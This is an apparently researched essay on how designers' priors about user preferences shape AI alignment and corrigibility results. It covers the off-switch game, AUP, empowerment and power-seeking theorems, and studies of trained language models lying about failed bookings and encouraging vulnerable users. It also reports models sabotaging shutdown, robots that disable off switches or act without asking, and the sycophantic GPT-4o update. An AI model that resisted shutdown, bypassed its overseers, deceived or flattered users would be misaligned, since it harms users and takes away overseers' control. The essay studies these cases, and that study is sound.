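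The algorithm keeps one mixture of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for their groups. After the user compares two responses, it updates those mixtures and gives more weight to groups whose own mixture would have done better than the blend. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most the limit for the whole population. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means it loses almost nothing.

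Brodkey and colleagues tested this method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They listed six overlapping groups, including one that contained everybody, and simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when a coffee was served at random. Nash learning therefore did worse for the worst-off group than a random choice. It raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second study, a language model playing various personas rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for the method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice.

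In the main experiments, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes β infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. With more realistic choices (β = 4), the result for coffee was similar, 1.09 compared with 1.27. The researchers chose the groups after looking at some of the ratings, which may have made group membership more informative than it would be for a company that listed its groups in advance.

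The guarantee also covers only the average member of each listed group. If a company lists its users by age and country, record-keepers may make up about 1 per cent of every group. Deleting old messages then has the highest average score in each group, even though every record-keeper loses 100 points.

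## How far do results about AI deference and side effects depend on the prior?

A record-keeper would lose nothing if the assistant asked before deleting old messages and followed the answer. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models when a machine has a reason to ask. The robot in the game can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human.

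If the robot asks, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is worth max(U, 0). If the robot decides alone, it should act when the average of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. For every user, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of either. The result holds for any prior. Asking also gives each user the better of the two outcomes, so its regret is zero under every utility function. An analyst who tests the robot against a slate would therefore recommend asking too.

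The result depends on the human's answer being linked to U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected. The result also applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a machine to do that as a difficult open problem. The theorem doesn't cover today's language models, which developers do not train as players in this game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments in which several such models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

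### When asking has a cost

The gain is never negative under any prior, but its size varies a great deal. Suppose a designer has fitted a Gaussian prior with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ. The gain from asking is then

σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. This comes to about 0.083 when σ is 1, but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5. If a question costs the user 0.01 points of attention, the robot should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.58.

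Suppose the designer fitted the prior to early adopters with similar tastes and got a standard deviation of 0.5, but the standard deviation among all customers is 1. The robot's prior implies that the action harms about 2 per cent of customers, so it doesn't ask. But the action actually harms 16 per cent, and customers overall are an average of 0.073 points worse off than if the robot had asked. Because it doesn't ask, the robot also never gets the answers that would have revealed the mistake. A fitted prior that is too narrow can thus remove the incentive to ask, although the theorem about free questions still holds.

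*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises the possibility of designing priors that favour deferring to humans. A designer could do this by making the prior wider than the data support. With a standard deviation of 2, the robot would ask even if each question lowered its score by 0.39 points. But the wider prior would also make the robot less useful, as it did in the off-switch paper's simulations, where the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

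### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They model mistakes with the standard formula for noisy choices, so the human allows the action with probability

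π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/τ)),

where a higher τ means more mistakes. Mistakes are rare when a lot is at stake. When τ is 1, for example, the human allows an action worth −3 points only 5 per cent of the time. For a Gaussian prior, the paper proves that the gain from asking is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

A correction is an answer that overrules what the robot would have done by itself, and π′ is the slope of π. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's answers depend strongly on U. The second term is the loss the corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. The table shows the gain for three priors, all with a mean of 1.

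| Standard deviation of prior | Users the action harms | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.21 |

In the last column, the human and the average value of the action are the same in every row, yet the robot should bypass her under the two narrower priors and ask her under the widest one. When people make mistakes, the prior affects whether the robot defers at all, even when asking is free. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

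*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not make the Gaussian assumption. According to Benavoli and colleagues, it treats an irrational human as someone who picks the worse option, which they consider unrealistic. However, this treatment makes the trade-off easy to calculate. If the human picks the worse option at a fixed rate, asking is worthwhile only when that rate is below about 0.4 per cent for the first prior in the table, 7 per cent for the second and 22 per cent for the third.

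Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that learns the human's utility from her choices. They prove that if she is only boundedly rational, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her utility. A system that produces a single best estimate, such as a standard neural network, does not do this. They also show that inconsistent choices are not always mistakes. A person who cannot compare two options may choose differently the next time, and the robot will take this as a sign that her judgment is unreliable. The traveller torn between Lisbon and Barcelona could lose influence over the assistant in this way.

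A prior with the wrong support can do more damage than one that is merely too narrow. Suppose the email assistant's prior contains only tidy users and searchers, who gain 10 and 4 points when it deletes their old messages. Every user in the prior benefits, so the assistant can interpret a refusal only as a mistake. If it thinks mistakes are possible, it expects asking to lead to a worse result, so it would rather disable the switch than leave it to the user, even when that user is a record-keeper. Missing features had a similar effect in the obedience experiments. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's more general finding that a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can leave a machine *incorrigible* (resistant to correction), even within an assistance game.

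Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn what the human wants might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. For example, an assistant that could work out from a user's messages whether she was involved in a lawsuit might not ask her.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, which means obeying it outranks any amount of success at the task. The robot then obeys the instruction whatever its prior over the task's rewards. But it also obeys when the person giving it is wrong, so the toddler could stop the car.

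### When the machine knows something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption made so far that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth, where not running it is worth 0.

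| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair earns 1 point on average.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75 points. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best the pair can do, so even with a perfectly rational user, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

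The example involves no conflict of interest or false belief, since the two players receive the same payoff and both know the rules of the game and the probabilities of each version and type of code. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, the game lasts one round, and the user makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original off-switch results hold only if getting feedback doesn't reduce the payoff, so a penalty for asking would be a further reason to bypass the user.

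No prior would make it best to ask every time. Suppose a share q of computers run version 2.0. Always asking then earns 2q points on average. Running legacy code and asking about modern code earns 1.5 + 0.5q, and discarding legacy code and asking about modern code earns 2.5q. For every q, at least one of these two policies beats always asking. The prior does affect what the assistant should do with legacy code. It should run the code if q is below three-quarters and discard it if q is above.

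Some guarantees hold for every prior. If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, there is a best pair of policies in which it always asks. The same is true if it can tell her everything it has observed. But a partial move toward either condition can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks a user who knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the best assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. Their average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but she has less control.

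The examples prove that bypassing a rational human can be optimal, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. "Optimal" here means that the choice has the highest average payoff in the model, and that payoff may leave out things people care about, such as being able to stop the machine.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case in which the human's prior makes asking pointless. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to fail, but its supervisor cannot see this. To her, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound, which she thinks is 70 per cent likely, and −840 if it is not. Its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it if she learned nothing from being asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot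 makes the grab without asking, and the stack falls.

The supervisor would intervene if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34 per cent, only four points higher. A better solution is for her and the robot to agree in advance that it asks only when it knows of a hazard. She then knows to stop the robot whenever it asks. Under this agreement, asking is worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that she minds accidents this much. That threshold doesn't depend on her estimate of the hazard.

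### Letting the human signal a goal

The prior can matter much less when the human and the robot have agreed on signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. The intended shape needs either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

A robot that treats the human's move as ordinary building work assumes that someone who wants the first shape always starts at the side, while someone who wants the second starts there half the time. A side block therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot's prior for that shape was 25 per cent, its posterior is 40 per cent, so it puts its own block on top and builds the second shape. Starting on top doesn't help the human, because that already rules out the first shape. Whenever the prior for the first shape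 is below one-third, a person who wants it cannot get it.

The paper's alternative is a robot that assumes the human chooses her move to show what she wants. Someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting on top, so placing a block on the side can signal the first shape. The robot then builds the right shape under any prior that gives both shapes some probability. This holds for every goal on the list, so it is a worst-case guarantee over that list.

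This guarantee has demanding conditions, though. The human and robot must both know the prior, the list of goals must be finite, and each goal must have its own move that signals it without any loss. With only two possible moves, the human can signal only two goals, so adding a third goal to the list would void the guarantee. The proof also considers the limit in which the human never picks an inferior move. If the human is less reliable, the robot's posterior depends on its prior again, and a goal with a very low prior probability needs a more reliable human to signal it.

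### Keeping options open for a later correction

Some designers try to limit the harm a machine does before anyone corrects it. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents in detail, does this without a prior fitted to people. The designer writes down a main reward and draws a set of auxiliary reward functions, often at random. After each action, the machine estimates the highest total it could still earn under each auxiliary function, and compares it with the total it could have earned after doing nothing. It then maximises

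main reward − λ × (average size of these changes),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose deleting old messages earns a main reward of 10. Deleting them also lowers the best attainable total under one auxiliary function from 20 to 8 and raises it under another from 10 to 12. The average size of these changes is 7, so with λ = 1 the adjusted reward is 10 − 7 = 3. If archiving the messages earns 6 and changes each total by 1, its adjusted reward is 5, so the assistant archives them. Neither auxiliary function has to describe anything a real user wants. The hope is that a machine that stays able to pursue many random goals will also be able to pursue the right one.

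Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connect this hope to assistance games. In their *delayed specification* game, the machine learns nothing about the true reward function until some later time t, when the human reveals it completely. They prove that until then the best policy maximises the sum of two terms:

- the average reward collected before time t;
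- the average of the best total that each reward function would allow from the state the machine is in at time t, discounted for the delay.

Both averages are over the prior, so this is an average-case result. If the correction never comes, only the first term remains, and the machine maximises the average reward function.

The mailbox example shows how much the second term can depend on the prior. Deleting immediately earns 1.09 points less on average than choosing the best policy for each user, so an assistant that will soon learn each user's type should wait if the delay loses fewer points than that. If the designer's data contained no record-keepers but still had ten tidy users for every searcher, waiting would appear to gain only 0.09 points, and the assistant would delete the messages to avoid even a small delay.

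Turner and colleagues tested AUP on two small grids. In one, the machine could reach its target by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck. In the other, the machine had to avoid bumping into a person. They compared AUP with a machine that pursued only the main reward, corrected both machines after ten steps, and scored them on 1,000 random reward functions.

| | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
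| Reward functions for which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage under the intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage under the opposite of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

AUP did better on average in both grids, but in the second it did no better than the simpler machine for about half of the reward functions. A few large gains produced the positive average. The last two rows are more encouraging, since AUP greatly improved the score under the intended reward and lost little under its opposite. But that test covered only two reward functions and did not search for the one under which AUP does worst. Turner and colleagues regard such methods as fairly insensitive to the choice of prior, but they leave a theoretical explanation to later work.

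The theorem also doesn't quite justify the method, because the delayed specification game rewards a machine for gaining options, whereas AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The difference could matter for safety because, as Turner and colleagues point out, a machine rewarded for having options may prevent people from correcting it. Correction could leave it less able to pursue its present objective. In the grids, a version that penalised only net gains behaved identically to AUP. The random auxiliary functions are themselves a uniform prior over the rewards of states, so they depend on how the designer divides the world into states.

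### Giving people more options

A machine can also try to preserve or increase the human's options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), an assistant maximises the human's *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly her present actions influence the states that follow. If every action leads to the same future, her empowerment is zero. Moving an obstacle out of her way increases her empowerment because she can then reach more places. The assistant needs to observe her actions but never estimates what she wants.

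A prior is still necessary to show that this helps her. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently long time horizon,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how reliably the human picks better actions and e is about 2.718. Empowerment therefore puts a floor under her average reward, and multiplying it by four doubles the floor. Her actual reward may be well above the floor, so it could still fall while her empowerment rises.

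The average covers different possible reward functions as well as chance events. The proof assumes a uniform prior over these functions, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed total weight among the states is equally likely. It also assumes that the human can eventually reach any state. The result is therefore an average over one prior and may not hold for an individual user.

That prior gives almost no probability to people with a single overriding goal. The chance that one state has more weight than all the others combined is about 2 per cent with ten states and about one in 18 million with 30. But many important decisions involve giving up options for the sake of one outcome. The paper's example is a couple who decide to have a child, which will limit their choice of holidays. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might get in their way.

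The experiments do not test this problem. In three layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, the empowering assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91, while an assistant that inferred the reward scored 60, 6.0 and 39. But the simulated humans all wanted to prepare dishes, which is generally easier with more freedom of movement.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

Turner's dissertation also contains theorems about the reward functions that an AI system itself might pursue. Suppose a system can reach three final states if it stays on and only one if someone switches it off. If the rewards of all four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, staying on is best for three-quarters of the possible reward functions. Turner proves much more general versions, in which most reward functions make it optimal to avoid deactivation. The main criticism of such counting is that training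 does not pick a goal at random from all possible reward functions, so what is true for most reward functions may not be true for most systems that developers are likely to produce. Turner partly addresses this by extending the theorems to many other decision-making procedures. Turner and colleagues add that a reward function used in training may not describe a system's goal at all. An analyst can use the theorems and the criticism to argue about how likely an AI system is to resist correction. But neither concerns what people want, so they can't be used to decide how many users of an email assistant are record-keepers.

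## When is it reasonable to assume the worst about what people want?

People who work on AI safety often plan as though everything will go as badly as it can. They have at least six different reasons for this, but most give little support to assuming the worst about people's utility functions.

### When something is optimising against you

Optimising a slightly wrong utility function can seek out its errors even if nobody means any harm, much as a burglar who tries every window will find the one that is unlocked among ninety-nine locked ones. Suppose one in every 10,000 of an assistant's possible replies would harm the user, and the reward model mistakenly scores these replies above all others. If the assistant writes several replies at random and sends the one with the highest score, it will send a harmful reply whenever it has written at least one.

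| Replies compared | Chance of sending a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The error is equally rare in every row, but a system that searches hard enough will almost certainly find it. By contrast, if 1 per cent of users are record-keepers, that share stays the same however many replies the email assistant compares, because its search doesn't change what users want. A designer can therefore use frequencies to predict which users will turn up, but not which mistakes in the utility function will matter.

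The distinction has exceptions. Some users deliberately reward bad behaviour to encourage more of it, and many ordinary users, just by pursuing their own goals, use software in situations its designers did not anticipate.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user feedback can learn to single out a small group whose feedback is a bad guide to their interests. The researchers trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, and ratings were a good guide to the interests of the other 98 per cent, the model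 learned to recognise the minority from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

The damage did not show up on standard tests for toxicity and for telling people what they want to hear. The model scored the same as before training, even though 2 per cent of the users it trained with were of this kind. Attempts to prevent harm sometimes replaced it with a different harm. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them.

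All the users were simulated, so the experiment does not measure how often real ratings reward harm, but it does suggest a drawback of personalisation. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A system that has detailed information about its user can correct a bad prior more quickly, but it can also identify users who will reward a bad answer.

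### Other reasons for pessimism

Sometimes most of the possibilities are bad. If a robot rearranged a stranger's kitchen at random, the stranger would probably dislike the result, since people usually put things where they want them. But this is a claim about probabilities, so it belongs in the prior. A designer who thinks 80 per cent of unfamiliar changes are unwelcome can build that estimate into the prior, and the ordinary average over reward functions will then favour caution.

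A researcher may also assume the worst to find a solution that works everywhere. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper, because a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier conditions. Similarly, a trash folder that keeps messages for a month helps a record-keeper, a grieving daughter and people whose reasons the designer would never guess. For this purpose, assuming the worst is useful only if the set of reward functions being considered is narrow enough to allow a better solution than doing nothing.

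Another argument concerns where developers should spend effort. Suppose the chance that an assistant serves a group well follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as developers put in more work. The curve is steepest at 50 per cent, where a little extra work raises the chance about 25 times as much as it does at 99 per cent. Developers should therefore work on a group they serve well half the time rather than one they serve well 99 per cent of the time, unless the second group is more than 25 times as large or has more at stake. By this argument, a developer whose product works for nearly everyone should study unusually difficult users, without assuming that the next user will be one of them.

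Small failures also add up. If a company ignores 100 unusual needs, each affecting one user in a thousand independently of the others, it will fail almost one user in ten. In practice, someone who is unusual in one way is often unusual in others, so fewer people would have a problem but some would have several. This is a good reason to put many rare preferences on a slate. But the argument depends on how common these preferences are, and would be much weaker if each need affected one user in a million.

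Finally, people tend to plan too optimistically. Known optimism justifies a correction of about the size of past errors, which may fall well short of the worst case. If a company's last few products had three times as many dissatisfied users as it had predicted, it should triple its estimate for the next one. In the mailbox example, that would raise the share of record-keepers from 1 to 3 per cent, still just below the level at which archiving becomes better on average.

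### Objections to worst-case analysis

One objection is that most machine learning problems have no solution in the worst case. If a person's next choice could be anything, any prediction could be wrong, no matter how many past choices the system has observed. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) estimates a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. This is impossible without some assumption, because the right answers could be anything. The paper assumes only that certain parts of the data are independent of one another once the right answer is known. Even this assumption proved unrealistic, and the method was brittle in practice.

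Low regret is easier to achieve than accurate prediction. Suppose an assistant has ten rules for guessing what a user will choose. A standard randomised algorithm gives more weight to the rules that have done well so far. Over 10,000 choices, it makes on average at most about 107 more mistakes than the best of the ten rules, whatever the user chooses, provided the choices don't depend on the algorithm's random draws. This guarantee requires no prior over users. But if the best rule is wrong half the time, the guarantee still allows the assistant to be wrong about half the time.

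This leads to a second objection, that the policy that does best in the worst case may be unacceptably bad. *Maximin*, an article about regulation, concludes that choosing rules by their worst outcomes will generally reduce well-being. One exception is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend avoiding those cases anyway.

The objection applies to policies that merely have the best worst case available, not to a policy whose worst score is good enough, since its average score must be at least as high. Such policies are harder to find. If a designer insists that no user should end up worse off than without the assistant, the only one of the three mailbox policies that qualifies is doing nothing, which helps no one. The designer can then conclude that the list of policies is too short and look for another, such as asking before deleting.

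An analyst also has to decide which possibilities to consider, because the worst case depends on that choice. *Minimizing worst case error* (2020) gives the example of a program guaranteed to calculate sines with an error below 10⁻⁸ for inputs from 0 to 2π. The program uses a polynomial, which grows without limit, so a large enough input can produce an error of any size.

An analyst studying human preferences might allow any reward function from a set of candidates but assume that people answer questions truthfully, or might assume that people want ordinary things but answer carelessly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an analyst who allows any reward function and any relation between rewards and behaviour can learn nothing about what people want by watching them. The analyst therefore has to fix part of the model, and data are usually the best guide to which part.

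Worst-case analysis often makes proofs simpler, because the analyst needs to consider only the single worst possibility and never has to describe a distribution. That is a good reason for a theorist to start there, but it isn't evidence about what people want, which a company with a million users still has to find out.

### Four facts about a setting

How much a designer should worry about the worst case depends on whether people can reverse the harm, whether anyone notices and corrects errors, whether the data represent the people affected, and how hard the system optimises.

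Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a researcher in a laboratory can break some hardware and try again, whereas a system in the real world often has to get the details right the first time. Whether a mistake can be undone can matter more than the choice of decision rule. If the email assistant deletes messages permanently, following the fitted prior loses a record-keeper 100 points. If she can restore them with an effort worth 8 points, she loses 8, compared with 5 for archiving, so the designer's choice of method makes little difference.

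Reversible harm still grows until somebody notices it. An update that harms 1,000 people a day will have harmed 3,000 if the company withdraws it after three days, and 90,000 if it takes three months. Ratings may not reveal the harm, because users often give them before they discover the mistake. A traveller whose assistant falsely reports a successful booking may give it a thumbs-up and learn only at the airport that there is no booking.

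The data can also omit people the assistant affects. An assistant that writes letters for landlords affects tenants, who never rate it. Ratings from more landlords would make the prior more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect what tenants want. The designer could survey tenants, but until then, a list of things they might reasonably want is better than a prior that gives their interests no weight.

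A system that picks the better of two replies puts little optimisation pressure on its utility function, while one trained on millions of ratings puts a great deal. Companies add more pressure when they test many versions of a product and release the winner. Suppose the true quality of each version and the error in measuring it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score of a single version is right on average, but the best of ten versions scores about 1.1 points above its true quality, and the best of 1,000 about 2.3 points above. The winner's true quality is also higher than average by the same amount, so the selection is still worthwhile. But if large errors are much more common than large differences in quality, nearly all of the winner's high score may come from error.

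Developers can rely mainly on a fitted prior for an assistant that suggests films, if the people who rate its suggestions are the ones who see them and the assistant changes little between versions. They need to search for the worst failures of a system that has been trained heavily on an approximate reward and acts irreversibly on people who cannot complain. Many products fall between these cases or have features of both.

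### A preference held by one user in 10,000

In a service with a billion users, a preference held by 0.01 per cent of them is shared by 100,000 people. Suppose an email provider plans to remove duplicate attachments. Most users would gain a little storage, worth 0.05 points to each of them, but 0.01 per cent need every copy as evidence and would lose 100 points each. The total gain is about 50 million points and the total loss is 10 million, so a designer with an accurate prior would go ahead.

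The designer probably doesn't have an accurate prior. A survey would need about 30,000 randomly chosen users for a 95 per cent chance of including even one member of the group. A trial of the change would not reveal the problem either, because the group's losses lower the average by only 0.01 points. A guarantee that covers 99 per cent of a billion users still leaves out 10 million.

Refusing to make any change that could harm somebody would protect the 100,000 but give up the 50 million points. A better solution uses both methods. An analyst who puts the group on a slate finds the loss without knowing how common it is. The designer can then use data to find a remedy that loses few points. Asking every user for permission, at a loss of 0.02 points each, would lose 20 million points to prevent a loss of at most 10 million. But if 1 per cent of users have mail with legal terms in it, and they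 include four-fifths of the group, asking only those users would lose 200,000 points and prevent a loss of up to 8 million.

The analyst cannot list every such group. A billion users could contain 10,000 separate groups of this size, each with a different unusual need. To decide which to test first, the analyst needs at least a rough idea of how many people are in each group and how much they could lose.

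Real services have reached this scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of the chatbot's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates do not show that the chatbot caused these problems.

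OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure. If a detector found every user with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, about 59 per cent of the users it flagged would be false alarms. The company therefore supplements usage data by testing its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad response.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

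OpenAI adopted several of these precautions after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, went wrong in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users to win their approval. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

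Its automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began a full rollback on Monday. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

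In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. OpenAI chose the version whose answers users preferred and which brought more of them back each day. This selection thus added to the pressure from training. After the rollback, the default was a version from March, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had also counted among the overly sycophantic ones.

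The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how common such harm was, or that training on ratings caused any particular crisis. The withdrawn update was also available for only a few days, while the cases span a longer period. But they do show who was most at risk from an assistant that agreed with everything.

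Other research points to a similar group. The MIT Media Lab, which studied ChatGPT's effects with OpenAI, found that people who become attached more easily in relationships were more likely to report harm from using a chatbot. People who used it longer each day also tended to have worse outcomes. These are correlations, and unhappy people may use chatbots more.

A larger A/B test would probably not have solved the problem. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, about seven in 10,000 randomly chosen users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those seven liked being told that their delusions were true, their ratings would have counted in the update's favour.

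A broader slate could have included a user who believes something false and is better off when the assistant disagrees. The update would probably have done badly for that user, whatever the average rating. Such a test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. When OpenAI later tested difficult cases deliberately, it found a large gap between two versions of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated version met the company's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version, which was already less inclined than GPT-4o to validate delusions. Because the conversations were difficult by design, neither figure describes ordinary use.

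Scoring a slate by the same thumbs-up ratings would have missed the problem, just as testing many weights on minutes and clicks missed the minutes that users regretted. Someone also has to decide what a good reply is, and the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Tests of short exchanges would have missed harm that builds up over weeks. A psychiatrist who helped evaluate GPT-5 said that even it had trouble recognising harmful patterns across a long conversation. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, so its analysts might have left the most vulnerable users off the list.

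Finding the problem would not have been enough if OpenAI had ignored it, as it ignored its expert testers' doubts. The company has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

A slate also could not have settled how agreeable the assistant should be. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This suits users who know which personality is good for them, but the people most easily harmed by flattery may also be the most likely to choose the friendly one.
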